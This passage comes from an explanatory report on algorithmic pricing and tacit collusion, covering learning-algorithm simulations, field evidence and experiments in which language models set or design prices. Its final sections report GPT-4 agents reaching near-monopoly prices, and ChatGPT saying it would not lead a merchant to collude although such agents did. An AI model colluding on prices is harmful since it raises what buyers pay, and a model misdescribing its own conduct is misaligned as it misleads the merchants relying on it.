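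Hansen and colleagues simulated two such sellers with 91 possible prices, from $0.10 to $1.00. The competitive price was $0.40, and the price that maximized joint profit was $0.80. Neither program received the other's prices, and each received its own profit with random noise added. The researchers ran 500 simulations at each of seven noise levels. Each simulation lasted two million periods, and they analyzed the last 1,000.

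Prices were higher when there was less noise. The median price was $0.47 with the most noise and $0.75 with the least. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of simulations with the most noise and 69% with the least.

They proved the extreme case for two prices and no noise. The 60-or-90 table from the beginning can illustrate it. Each program first tries both prices once. Suppose A charges 60 while B charges 90, and then they swap. Both programs have now recorded 4,500 for a price of 60 and 2,700 for a price of 90. With identical records and no randomness, they make the same choice in every period from the third on, so 60 always earns 3,600 and 90 always earns 4,050. The bonus makes both programs retry 90 from time to time, always in the same period, and the average for 90 gradually overtakes the average for 60. The share of periods at 60 eventually shrinks towards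 zero.

Noise prevents this by giving the two programs different records, so they try prices at different times. Two other simulations support this explanation. When both programs instead chose a random price 1% of the time and otherwise chose the price with the best average, the median price was $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level. When one seller used UCB and the other instantly matched its price, prices were as high as a monopolist's.

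The result depends heavily on the two programs being alike. The proof assumes that they use the same method and start together, and that there is no noise. Baek and colleagues cite other work proving that certain programs with built-in randomness converge to the competitive price, even though those programs also have data only on their own profits.

There is little evidence from real markets. Hansen and colleagues re-analysed the Amazon prices that Chen and colleagues had collected, using the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 products. The correlation between the two sellers' prices was typically close to either 0 or 1. The prices were more closely correlated, and higher relative to other sellers' prices, where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. This fits the simulations, but shared cost changes could also make prices move together, and the researchers had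 no data on costs or on the programs in use. Pairs in which neither seller had been flagged as algorithmic had the highest median correlation, 0.54. This doesn't show whether programs that ignore rivals were responsible, because Chen and colleagues' method flagged sellers that tracked rivals' prices, which such programs wouldn't do on purpose.

### Sellers that never stop experimenting

These results don't show whether a seller should want such a program. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, compare "oblivious" sellers, which leave rivals' prices out of their demand estimates, with "informed" sellers, which include them. Both kinds fit a line to noisy sales data, calculate the best price and add a small random amount to it, drawn independently for each seller.

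Wu and Zeevi prove that if all sellers are oblivious, meaning their models of demand leave out their rivals, and the random variation in their prices fades over time, each seller's average price converges, but to a level that isn't fixed in advance. In their simulations of two sellers whose variation faded on the same schedule, most runs ended above the competitive price, and some came close to the price that maximizes joint profit. When one seller kept varying its price much more than the other, the high prices disappeared and the results clustered around the competitive price.

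Because r compares the joint movement of the two prices with the variation in the seller's own price, a seller that adds a lot of independent variation makes its own r small. It then learns its true slope and ends up charging close to its best response, while the other seller generally keeps earning less than it would at its own best response. Each therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rival, and Wu and Zeevi argue that this pushes both towards random price variation that never fades.

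They prove that prices converge to the competitive level if sellers never stop randomising their prices and the variation is large enough relative to the effect of rivals' prices. The proof requires a very strict condition, but prices also converged in all 18 simulated settings that violated it by factors of roughly 10 to 100. Baek and colleagues reach a different result because their sellers stop randomising once the programs take over pricing.

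Permanent variation costs money. In the running example, a seller that randomly adds or subtracts 3 loses an average of 9 per period. Informed sellers can let their variation fade and still learn the true demand. Wu and Zeevi's simulations of two sellers, in which the competitive revenue was about 3.19 per period, show the difference:

| Sellers | First seller's revenue | Second seller's revenue |
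|---|---|---|
| Both oblivious, larger variation | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Both oblivious, smaller variation | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| First oblivious, second informed | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| Both informed | 3.19 | 3.19 |

If each owner chooses which kind of program to use, the only equilibrium is for both to choose informed programs. Wu and Zeevi conclude that high prices among oblivious sellers are better understood as "failures to learn" than as collusion. This weakens Hansen and colleagues' suggestion that sellers might jointly benefit from deliberately using a wrong demand model, or being "willfully misspecified". But the comparison assumes that oblivious sellers keep experimenting. Two owners who install such programs, let the experiments fade and never reconsider their choice could still end up with high prices.

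### When the error lowers prices or hurts its owner

A negative r makes sellers charge too little. Suppose the two sellers offer discounts in alternate weeks, so that A charges 55 and then 35 while B charges 35 and then 55. A sells 52.5 units in the first week and 82.5 in the second, and estimates that it loses 1.5 units of sales for each 1 it adds to its price. Each program then charges 45 and earns 3,038, well below the competitive profit. Buyers benefit, and neither owner can see from its own data that anything is wrong.

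The error can also hurt one seller and help the other. Suppose the prices rise and fall together, but B's moves by 15 whenever A's moves by 10. A's r is then 1.5 and B's is about 0.67. If those values persist, A settles at 106 and earns only 2,828, while B settles at 86 and earns 4,920. A's error is larger because its price varied less than B's.

An informed rival can take advantage of the mistake too. Suppose both sellers have been charging 90, and B's owner switches to a program that includes A's price in its estimate of demand and sets the most profitable price in response. If A's program keeps estimating that each price increase of 1 loses half a unit of sales, prices settle at 81.8 for A and 65.5 for B. A's profit falls from 4,050 to 3,347, while B's rises from 4,050 to 4,284. So even when both sellers benefit from ignoring each other's prices, either would gain by being the first to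 take the other's price into account.

### How to check a program for this error

Adding the rival's price to the demand estimate may not be enough. If the two prices have always moved together, the data contain no week in which only one changed, so no calculation can separate their effects. The owner first has to randomise its own price so that it sometimes changes when the rival's does not.

A simple method is to toss a coin each period and add 3 to the price or subtract 3. The coin must have no connection with the season, with expected demand or with the rival's experiments. The owner then compares three estimates of how many units it loses for each 1 it adds to its price:

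1. From the old records, using only its own price.
2. From the randomised periods, using only its own price.
3. From the randomised periods, using both sellers' prices.

If the old prices moved in step, the first estimate in the running example is 0.5. If B doesn't react to the test, the second and third estimates are both about 1, and their difference from the first shows that the old data misled the program. If B reacts within the period with its best response, the second estimate is 0.875 and the third is still 1. The second then includes B's real reaction, which the owner can expect to continue as long as B keeps its rule. If B takes a day to react, each test price has to stay in place for more than a day to capture the reaction.

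The test takes many periods when demand is noisy. If random demand typically moves sales by 10 units per period, estimating the slope to within about 0.2 takes about 1,100 periods with price changes of 3. Price changes of 6 cut this to about 280 periods but cost 36 per period instead of 9, so the total cost is about 10,000 either way.

Fisher, Gallino and Li (2016), in *Competition-Based Dynamic Pricing in Online Retailing*, ran a randomised price test at an online retailer to estimate a demand model that includes competitors. Sellers that use the same software vendor need to take extra care, because switching them to test prices at the same hours would bring back the correlation between their prices that the test is meant to remove.

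## Predicting programs that learn by trial and error

The programs in the previous section can't tell a rival's price cut from a drop in demand. Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, can take rivals' prices into account, so a program that uses it might learn to punish price cuts. Most simulations of learning sellers use Q-learning, although Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that it is widely used in real pricing. Researchers like Q-learning because it needs no knowledge of the market, has few settings and stores everything it learns in a table they can inspect.

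### How Q-learning works

The table has a row for each situation the program can distinguish, called a state, and a column for each price it can charge. Suppose both sellers in the running example can charge only 60 or 90, and each program stores the last price each seller charged. Each program's table then has four rows and two columns, which makes eight cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that state. As before, d is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round.

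After each round, the program updates one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + d × highest value in the new state's row)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest round gets. Suppose α is 0.15, d is 0.95, and both sellers charged 90 last time. A's table still holds its starting values, which are based on B picking prices at random. If B did that, charging 60 would earn A an average of 4,050 per round, which is worth 81,000 if it continues forever. A now charges 60 while B charges 90, and A earns 4,500. A's value for charging 60 after both sellers charged 90 becomes 0.85 × 81,000 + 0.15 × (4,500 + 0.95 × 81,000), or about 81,068. The other seven cells stay the same.

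The program explores by picking some of its prices at random. In most simulations, it picks almost all of them at random at first and hardly any by the end.

Against a rival with a fixed rule, Q-learning eventually finds a best response if it tries every price in every state often enough. This is no longer guaranteed when the rival is learning too. While B still picks prices at random, A can undercut without consequences, and it correctly learns that pricing at 60 earns 675 more per round than pricing at 90. If B later learns to answer 60 with 60, A's estimates are out of date. As A revises them, its behaviour changes, which makes B's estimates out of date too.

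### High prices in simulations

The best-known simulations are in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers with equal costs chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the price that maximizes joint profit. Each program stored both sellers' prices from the previous round, so its table had 225 states and, with one cell per price in each state, 3,375 cells. A run ended once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took between about 400,000 rounds and several million.

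The programs gained 70 to 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. At the settings Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the average gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. When one of two sellers had a unit cost that was a quarter of the other's, the gain was still 71%.

Individual runs were less predictable than these averages. Both sellers ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of runs. In another 37% they charged constant but different prices, and in the rest their prices cycled.

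To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round and then let both follow the rules they had learned. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3 to 4%. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering. The researchers argue that this further fall makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain if prices were just returning to a stable level.

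Two other results support them. Programs without memory, which can't punish anything, gained little more than the coarse price list alone would produce. Programs that gave much less weight to later profits, with d at 0.35, gained only 16%.

### Could the high prices be a mistake?

A program may keep its price high because a cut wouldn't raise its profit, or because it never learned that a cut would. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious collusion. Buyers pay the same either way, but the difference matters for forecasting because spurious collusion can end as soon as one owner installs a better program.

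Asker, Fershtman and Pakes traced high prices to Q-learning's practice of updating only the value of the price it has just charged. Their evidence, which *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) summarises, came from programs without memory. In the running example, suppose both programs consider only current profit, have a learning rate of 0.1, and value a price of 90 at 3,900 and a price of 60 at 4,300. Both charge 60 and earn 3,600, so the value of 60 falls. After nine rounds it is below 3,900, and both programs switch to 90 together. They now earn 4,050, so the value of 90 rises and they keep charging it. Eventually one of them learns from a random price cut that 60 earns more, and the pattern starts again.

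If each program also calculated what 90 would have earned while the rival charged 60, it would find a profit of only 2,700. The value of 90 would fall too, and both programs would stay at 60. In the experiments by Asker and co-authors, updating the value of every price this way brought prices down to the competitive level. But the program needs an estimate of demand to do this, because it never sees the profits from prices it didn't charge.

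Abada and Lambin blame poor exploration for collusion among Q-learners, and their later work with a co-author found none when the programs explored enough. But Calvano and colleagues had found that profit gains tended to be largest when the programs explored extensively. The findings may be compatible, because exploration always eventually faded out in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues.

Den Boer and co-authors criticised the forced price cut as a test. They showed that a cut can be unprofitable, and prices can recover, even when the two rules are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. They concluded that a proper test has to check every way of departing from the learned price, which they did for programs with two prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the forced cut for its own trained programs, which seemed simply to return to their usual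 price after a shock.

### Computing the best response to a trained program

With more prices, there are too many possible departures to list, but a computer can find the best one directly. The analyst first switches off learning and exploration in B's program, which turns it into a fixed rule. The value of each state to A is then:

value = the highest, over A's prices, of (profit this round + d × value of the next state)

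The computer starts with a guess for the value of every state and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The prices that produce the highest values are A's best response. If they earn no more than A's current rule, and the same is true for B, the two programs are in equilibrium.

This calculation can give a different answer from the forced price cut. Suppose A has learned to always charge 90. B also charges 90, but drops to 75 for one round after A undercuts its price of 90. The analyst forces A down to 67.5 for one round. A gains 506 in that round, then loses 675 in the next, when it returns to 90 while B charges 75. With d at 0.95, the cut costs A about 135 overall, so B's punishment appears to work.

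A's best response is to keep undercutting B. It charges 67.5 when B charges 90, earning 4,556, and 63.75 when B charges 75, earning 4,064. Both profits are above 4,050, and A's discounted profit rises by about 6.6%. B's reaction hurt A in the test only because A went straight back to 90.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, made this calculation for 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. The one-round cut lost money in 92% of pairs, much as before. But switching to the best response would have raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only one pair had both programs already playing best responses.

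Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one program in each pair to raise its price to the joint-profit level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program reacted by cutting its price, just as it did after a price cut. In 89% of pairs, prices ended up in the same place from every possible starting point. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92% of their runs and taken it as a sign that the programs restart cooperation after a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that such a pair would return to the same prices after any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, although they took almost three times as long.

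The two studies disagree about how well the programs do against each other. Calvano and colleagues reported that both programs played best responses in about half of the runs, with an average shortfall of 0.2%, and saw very little room to exploit a trained program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that this check covered only single departures from a program's own rule. Calvano and colleagues do refer to best responses, but they also describe solving linear equations, which fits a calculation that holds the program's later choices fixed. Training may explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained pairs of programs under the original stopping rule, the average gain from a best response fell to 10.4%, but they retrained only five pairs, which is too few to settle the question.

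Even so, the disagreement has a limited effect on the forecast, because both studies found that the trained programs keep prices high and make a simple price cut unprofitable. The newer one suggests that the prices would fall if an owner worked out a longer plan.

### Faster programs and simultaneous price changes

A million rounds would take 114 years if sellers changed prices every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, therefore tried a more modern method called soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to estimate the value of prices and choose among them. What it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it can explore more where it is less certain. In the same market, pairs of these programs raised prices above the competitive level within 50,000 rounds, which is still almost six years of hourly price changes.

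The profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10 to 60% across 100 runs. This is modest, since Frick's benchmark for prices picked uniformly at random is 40%. He then forced one seller at a time to cut its price for one round. The cut did not raise that seller's profit in 36% of these tests, which he treats as evidence of effective punishment. When it did raise profit, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

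The 36% is weak evidence that the programs learned to punish, because the figure was 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. A price cut can be unprofitable just because prices are already low, so the share is hard to interpret without the price level. Frick did find that, in the runs that passed the test, prices dropped after a cut and then recovered. But he tried only one-round cuts and, as a check, five-round cuts, so nobody has yet calculated how much a best response would gain against these programs.

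Most such simulations make sellers change prices at the same moment or take strict turns. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learners change prices at random times and varied how often the changes coincided. Programs without memory reached high prices only when their changes usually coincided. In the 60-or-90 example, both have to switch from 60 to 90 in the same round. If A switches alone, it earns 2,700 until B's next price change, and it learns to go back to 60.

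For programs that did take the rival's price into account, the result depended on what they could see:

| What each program sees | Both change prices together | Each changes prices separately |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own profits | High prices if exploration is low | Competitive prices |
| The rival's average price since its own last change | High prices | Prices little higher than with random play |
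| The rival's current price | High prices | High prices |

Conjeaud and colleagues ran only ten simulations at each setting for the programs that observe prices, but the results differed greatly between programs that saw average prices and those that saw current prices. Amazon sends repricers their rivals' current offers, so staggered price changes would probably offer little protection on Amazon. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies of the rule point to higher prices and tacit collusion.

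### A learner against a fixed rule

So far, both sellers have used the same kind of program. An owner who knows that a rival uses Q-learning may prefer a different program, and den Boer and co-authors doubt that two profit-seeking owners would both choose Q-learning.

The easiest case to predict is a learner against a rule that never changes. Given enough time and exploration, the learner finds its best response, which an analyst can calculate in advance. If B always charges 90 in the running example, A learns to charge 67.5. If B copies A's price from the round before, A has to weigh a quick gain from undercutting against a lower price from B in the next round. Its best constant price is:

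p = 90 ÷ (1.5 − d/2)

With d at 0.95, A settles at about 87.8, and B follows. If A maximized only its current-round profit, it would settle at 60. The same fixed rule can therefore lead to almost any price between the competitive and joint-profit levels, depending on how heavily the learner weights future profit.

B's rule has to stay in force until A has learned it. A program that has finished learning is harder to predict, because it applies what it learned about one rival to another. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested their trained programs, with learning switched off, against a scripted seller that starts at a high price and drops to the competitive price forever if anyone undercuts it. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it, although not doing so would have kept its price high.

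The programs did little better when paired with programs of the same kind from other training runs. Their prices were 67% of the way from the competitive price to the joint-profit price with their training partners, but only 13% of the way with the new ones. In the running example, the price would fall from about 80 to 64. Calvano and colleagues had swapped partners in the same way but left learning on. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. A vendor that trains its program against a copy of itself therefore learns little about how the program will price against other sellers.

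### Programs with no regret

Some learning methods allow a forecast without simulation. A no-regret program eventually earns about as much per round as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. This is enough to predict the outcome in the running example if both sellers use such programs.

Let x be the distance of A's price from 60, and y the distance of B's. A gives up x² − xy/2 by not charging 60 in that round, and B gives up y² − xy/2. Together they give up x² + y² − xy, which is at least half of x² + y². If neither program has any regret left on average, x and y must be close to zero in almost every round. If each still has a regret of 9 per round, x² + y² averages at most 36, so both prices are typically within 6 of the competitive price. The proof doesn't depend on which no-regret method either owner chose.

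This forecast doesn't hold in every market. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) explains that some no-regret programs can keep prices high if the cheapest seller takes every sale. It proves that prices do become competitive if both programs are "mean-based", a common type that mostly chooses prices with high average profits so far.

A stricter standard, no swap regret, also leads to competitive prices if both sellers meet it. Swap regret is how much more a program could have earned by choosing a replacement for each price it used and charging that replacement every time. Suppose A charges 70 whenever B charges 80, and 50 whenever B charges 40, and the two cases are equally common. A earns an average of 3,600, the same as if it had always charged 60, so its regret is zero. But replacing every 70 with 65 and every 50 with 55 would have earned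 it 25 more per round, so its swap regret is 25 per round. Researchers have proposed audits of pricing software based on this measure.

High prices can return when only one seller uses a no-regret program. In the main model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a single buyer always buys from the cheaper of two sellers, costs are zero and the highest possible price is 1. The first seller installs any no-regret program. The second then looks for a profitable way to price against it, such as drawing its prices at random from a fixed distribution.

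In one suitable distribution, the second seller never charges less than 0.37. For any price p between 0.37 and 1, the chance that it charges more than p is 0.37 ÷ p, and it charges exactly 1 in 37% of rounds. Any price in this range earns the learner about 0.37 per round, because a higher price wins proportionally fewer sales. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice, and the learner settles there. It makes 37% of the sales at almost 1, and the second seller makes the rest at an average of 0.58. Each earns about 0.37, and the buyer pays 0.74 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

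The second seller's prices don't depend on what the learner does, so it isn't threatening anyone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a no-swap-regret program and a suitable fixed distribution can form an equilibrium. Neither owner would then gain by choosing a different program, so neither is making a mistake. This contradicts the common view among economists that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimise.

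The effect is much weaker when buyers are less sensitive to price. In the running example, the second seller's best fixed choice is 64.3, the price from the section on commitment, and the learner responds with 61.1. Randomising doesn't help, because with this demand the learner reacts only to the average price. The Buy Box, where a small price cut takes many sales, lies somewhere between the two cases.

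The type of learner also affects how much a rival can gain by manipulating it. According to Hartline, a rival that changes its prices over time can earn more against some ordinary no-regret programs than it could by committing to a fixed strategy, but it can't do so against a no-swap-regret program. In the running example, this limits the rival to about 3,616 per round in the long run.

### When two different learners meet

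Researchers have tested pairs of different learning programs much less than pairs of identical ones, so there is no reliable ranking of which programs outperform which others. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) treats the choice of learning program as the designer's decision and finds support for the idea that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion. It also notes that the best choice depends on how the owner judges success. An owner who counts only the final profits can let a program experiment freely, but one who counts every day's profits has to include the profit lost to each experiment.

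The outcome is easier to predict when one program learns faster than the other. Suppose B's program tries each price for a month, while A's program finds its best response within a day. Almost all of B's data on a price then come from days when A has already adapted to it. B therefore behaves like the slow seller in the earlier section on speed and settles near 64.3, with A near 61.1, and the faster learner again gains more.

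The slower learner can also lose. In the worked example with the one-round punishment, suppose B's program stops learning while A's continues and finds its best response. A's average profit rises to 4,310 per round, while B's falls from 4,050 to 3,277. B's profit stays lower until its owner turns learning back on or replaces the program.

Programs that are still learning can produce chaos, in which the price path never repeats and a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different path. Once both programs have stopped learning and exploring, they act as fixed rules with a limited list of prices, so their prices eventually settle or cycle, as described earlier.

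A simple learner shows how this can happen. In each round, it estimates how much extra profit it would earn by raising its price by 1, and then changes its price by k times that amount, as a fraction of the current price. If both sellers use this program and start at the same price p, their next price is:

p × (1 + k × (90 − 1.5p))

The price stays put at 60, where the extra profit is zero, but whether the programs get there depends on k, the size of their steps:

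| k | What happens to prices |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | They settle at 60 |
| 0.025 | They alternate between about 70 and 43 |
| 0.03 | They move irregularly between about 21 and 76 |

With k at 0.01, a price of 50 leads to 57.5 and then 59.7. With larger steps, both programs overshoot 60 and then overcorrect. With k at 0.03, a small difference between two price paths grows by roughly 40% per round on average, so a one-cent difference at the start typically grows to thousands of cents within about 25 rounds. Even an analyst who knows both programs exactly can't predict next month's price without knowing today's to many decimal places. The analyst can still predict that the price will stay between 21 and 76, and can still advise taking smaller steps.

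This formula shows that prices can be irregular even without changes in demand or random experiments. It comes from a deliberately simple program, so it isn't evidence that real pricing software behaves chaotically.

### German petrol stations

The main evidence from a real market is Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations. Bichler and colleagues report that in areas with two competing stations, margins rose by 28% when both had adopted pricing algorithms. When only one had, margins didn't change significantly. Prices also didn't change at stations without a local competitor, which suggests that the software raised margins by changing how stations competed, rather than by making each one better at judging demand.

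The increase took about two years, and stations changed their prices roughly once an hour, according to Frick. That is only about 17,500 rounds. Q-learners starting from scratch would need far more rounds, and even Frick's faster programs took 50,000. A vendor could shorten the process by training its program in a simulation first, but the experiments with unfamiliar partners suggest that the programs would then lose much of their coordination.

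Other explanations fit the timing at least as well. Two stations might use fixed rules that match each other's prices, or programs that ignore rivals when they estimate demand. Or the owners might have done the learning, adjusting their settings as they saw how the other station reacted. Frick notes that people who learned to collude without software took about as long.

Price data alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because they show what the stations charged but not how a program would have responded to a price cut that no station tried. To find out, investigators would need copies of both programs, so they could force a price cut and calculate each program's best response to the other.

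## Pricing by people and by language models

In a simulated market, researchers can have copies of both sellers' programs, unlike at the German petrol stations. Hillenbrand and colleagues asked people to build pricing rules and saved every rule, so they could see which features raised the price and replay any rule against any other.

The experiment produced usable data from 966 people in 483 pairs. Each pair played five games of 50 periods and could redesign their rules between games. In every period, one buyer bought from the cheaper seller, and a coin flip settled ties. If both sellers charged the competitive price of 2, each would earn 1 per period on average, compared with 5 at the joint-profit price of 10. The participants weren't professional sellers, but part of their pay depended on their profits.

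Building a rule meant filling in a form that resembled a commercial repricer's dashboard. The form had fields for a starting price and for how to respond to winning the Buy Box, losing it, and reaching either price limit.

### Six versions of a dashboard

Hillenbrand and colleagues randomly gave each pair one of six versions of the form. All six allowed the same 67,068 distinct rules and differed only in their advice and shortcuts. The market price in the table is the lower of the two sellers' prices, averaged over all periods and games.

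| Version of the form | Average market price | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.43 | |
| Neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 0.09 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 | 0.70 |
| Warning and a chatbot that favours cooperation | 4.15 | 0.72 |
| Warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 | 0.83 |
| Warning and a one-click cooperative rule | 5.28 | 1.85 |

Without help, people kept the price above the competitive level, but only by 18% of the distance from 2 to 10. A short text about price wars and long-run profit raised the average price by 0.70. The one-click button had the largest effect. It filled in a matching rule with a starting price of 10, and the text next to it explained that both sellers would earn more if both used it. But only 40% of the rules in that group were matching rules. If sellers chose independently, both members of a pair would have one only 16% of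 the time, which helps explain why the average price stayed far below 10.

The neutral chatbot's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence about advice from better language models, because both chatbots ran on Llama 3.3, which Meta released in 2024. Also, about a quarter of the people with the neutral chatbot never wrote to it.

Many of the rules in the baseline group had obvious weaknesses. About 35% undercut the rival or kept lowering their own price. Another third either made no attempt to win the Buy Box back after losing it or fitted no category. Only 8% were matching rules. A rule that doesn't try to win the Buy Box back is easy to exploit. If it stays at 8 after losing, a rival can charge 7 and take every sale until the game ends.

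People also rarely built the resetting rules that produce price cycles on Amazon. In the group whose menu included one, it made up 30% of the rules. Hillenbrand and colleagues suspect that real sellers use resetting rules mainly because vendors promote them.

Average prices showed no trend over the five games in any group, although participants saw the full price history after each game. Within a game, prices in the one-click group fell by about 1 over the 50 periods, more than in any other group, but they remained the highest.

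### Starting prices and lenient rules

The starting price matters so much because many rules have no way to raise prices later. Suppose each seller keeps its price after winning the Buy Box and matches the rival after losing it. If both start at 10, they stay at 10 for all 50 periods. If one starts at 4, the other drops to 4 and both stay there. Prices can still fall from a high start, though. Two sellers that start at 10 and undercut each other by 1 reach the minimum after eight price changes, and the market price averages 2.72 over the game.

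Hillenbrand and colleagues measured how a rule behaves after the start by calculating the average price it would set across all the situations its own behaviour leaves possible. They scaled the result so that a rule that always charges 2 scores 0 and one that always charges 10 scores 1. A pair's leniency is the product of its two scores. Two rules that each score 0.5 have a leniency of 0.25, while scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09, so one harsh rule keeps the pair's leniency low even when the other is soft.

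They then checked how much of the difference between the six groups these two measures could explain. After they allowed for the lower of the pair's two starting prices, the effect of the one-click button shrank from 1.85 to 0.23, which is small enough to be due to chance. Leniency predicted market prices about as well as starting prices did, but the button's effect was still 1.38 after allowing for leniency alone. Together, the two measures accounted for about half of the variation in market prices, and each had a larger effect when the other was high.

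These figures suggest that the opening prices alone give an analyst a good clue to where prices will stay in a market like this one. They don't show what would happen if an owner changed only the starting price, because the same person chose both parts of each rule, and the button entered a price of 10 and a matching rule together.

### The same rules against strangers

Both members of a pair always had the same version of the form, as if they used the same vendor. Hillenbrand and colleagues tested whether prices would also rise when competitors used different vendors. They took the rules from everyone's first game and calculated the market price for each rule against every rule from the baseline group, a total of 169,840 matchups.

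Baseline rules averaged 3.23 against each other. Rules from the warning group raised the average by 0.33 and rules from the one-click group raised it by 0.63, while rules from the neutral chatbot group made no significant difference. The one-click effect was about a third of its size in the original pairs. This comparison is rough because the original figure covers all five games, but it suggests that most of the increase depended on both sellers having the same button.

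Buyers would pay more even if only one seller had received the advice, though the increase would be smaller. It is less clear whether that seller would gain, because the rematching results include the market price but not each seller's profit. A seller using a lenient rule can raise the market price while its rival makes most of the sales.

### Rules written by language models

Hillenbrand and colleagues also gave the baseline form to language models. They used Llama 3.3 and two models from early 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The newer two can run in a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Each of these two was run with the mode on and with it off, so together with Llama there were five kinds of rule designer.

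Llama's rules led to lower prices than people's baseline rules did. The highest prices in the study, including those of every human group, came from pairs of GLM-5 designers in reasoning mode. Most models ended up with matching rules and high starting prices, especially in reasoning mode. They did this without a button or warning, so a capable model can find on its own the rule that the one-click dashboard recommended to people.

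These prices depended on the partner. When the researchers paired all five kinds in every possible combination, the average price over 75 pairs was 3.55, about the same as for people without help. Among the 15 pairs in which both designers used reasoning, the average was 5.20, close to the 5.28 in the one-click group. The 5.20 average is limited evidence about mixed markets because only two of the five kinds used reasoning. In ten of those 15 pairs, a model faced a copy of itself, and the other five paired Qwen with GLM-5.

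These models played no part once a game had started. Other researchers have let language models set every price themselves.

### Two versions of an instruction

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for each of two sellers. They used the same simulated market as the best-known Q-learning study. In each of 300 periods, the model received its cost, an upper limit for sensible prices, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods. It also received notes it had written to itself in the previous period. It received neither the demand formula nor any indication that its rival was a program.

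Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority and asked the model to explore different strategies. They differed in a few lines:

- The first version added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The second suggested risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

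Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Both versions ended with prices above the competitive level, but prices were clearly higher in the first. Its profits came close to a monopolist's, and some of its prices went above the joint-profit level.

The models given the first version knew that a lower price would usually sell more, and consistently said so when the researchers asked. Mentioning undercutting may have mattered because it drew attention to the idea, but the second version also encouraged aggressive experiments, so the comparison doesn't show which phrase lowered the prices. It does show that a seller can't predict a rival's prices just from knowing which model the rival uses. A seller normally can't see the rival's instructions, and may not realise how much the wording of its own instructions matters.

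Language models can set prices without first being trained in the market. At one price change an hour, a run of 300 periods takes less than two weeks, whereas Q-learning would need decades. But a two-week run can't show whether high prices would last for months or survive a change in costs. Fish and colleagues report that high prices also appeared when demand changed randomly, when products were unequal and when different pricing programs shared a market. The results also held for GPT-5.2, a much later model, with its reasoning effort set to high.

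### What a model's notes reveal

GPT-4 had to write out its reasoning and plans before it set a price. Fish and colleagues searched 88,419 sentences from these plans and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. About 60% of those were written under the first version of the instructions, the one with higher prices.

A model's stated reason for a price may not be what produced it, so the researchers tested whether the model's notes affected its prices. They returned to an early period of a finished run, deleted the notes, inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars and asked for a new price. Across 3,024 such tests, the average price rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

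The opposite results make it hard to attribute the whole effect to deleting the old notes. The model's notes clearly influence its prices. The evidence that fear of a price war kept prices high in the original runs is weaker, because fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned one. Fish and colleagues suggest that the first version of the instructions makes the model cautious even when it doesn't write about price wars. As evidence, they note that the inserted warnings raised prices by only 0.020 with that version, compared with 0.058 with the second.

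Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. A price cut of 1 by the rival was followed by a cut of about 0.10 in the next period with the first version, and 0.02 with the second. Part of each change also carried over into later periods. They read this as consistent with rewards and punishments, but ordinary competition can produce the same pattern. In the running example, a seller that always chooses its best response, and never punishes, cuts its price by 0.25 for each 1 that its rival cuts. Calculating the best response to a language model would be a stronger test, but this is harder than for a Q-learner because a language model has no small table of states.

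Asking a model in advance how it will behave is even less reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said no. A merchant could rely on that answer in good faith and still end up charging prices above the competitive level.

### Four models in eleven markets

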